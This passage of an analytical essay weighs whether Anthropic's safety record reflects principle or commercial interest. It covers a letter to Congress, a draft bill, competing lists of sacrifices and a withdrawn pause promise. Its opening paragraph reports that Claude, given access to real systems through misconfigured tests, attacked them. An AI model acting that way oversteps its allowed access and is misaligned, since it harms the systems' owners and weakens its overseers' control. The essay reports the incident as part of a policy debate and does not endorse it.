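The letter to Congress is more revealing. Misconfigured tests had given Claude access to real systems, but that doesn't explain why it attacked them. A lab meant to warn people about misaligned AI had good reason to tell lawmakers that its own models might be an example, while its business interest favored blaming the configuration. The correction helps Anthropic's case, though less than getting it right unprompted would have. The letter may also have been one person's mistake.

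The draft bill is mixed evidence about the motive. Its provision on internal use would be a real restriction on a lab that does much of its research with unreleased models. But the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a court before anyone could halt a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks a government should be able to block such a model immediately and argue about it afterwards, and he reads the court requirement as a choice to put business interests first. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the power to block models must be guarded against abuse. A company worried only about safety could hold that view, but it also benefits a company that sells models.

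Most of the sacrifices on Amodei's list were of revenue, political favour or stock. Calvin's list is mostly about Anthropic's position at the frontier, where the company has given up much less. Even Mythos stayed available to Anthropic's own researchers while customers waited. Together, the lists suggest that the company will give up a good deal for its principles as long as it can stay at the frontier. That is consistent with the race to the top, which requires Anthropic to be there, but also with a company that cares about safety and cares more about winning.

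Both men chose their examples after the event, which makes it easy to find nine for either side. A lab can provide better evidence by saying in advance when it will give something up, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it promised to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards. If that had happened while competitors were close behind, everyone could have seen whether Anthropic paused. Anthropic has since removed the promise, which was the clearest test of its motive.

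The delayed training run offers a partial substitute. If the run's safeguards are still inadequate in January and Anthropic waits longer, it will give up some of its place at the frontier for no obvious commercial reward, while competitors train their own models and its new shareholders watch.
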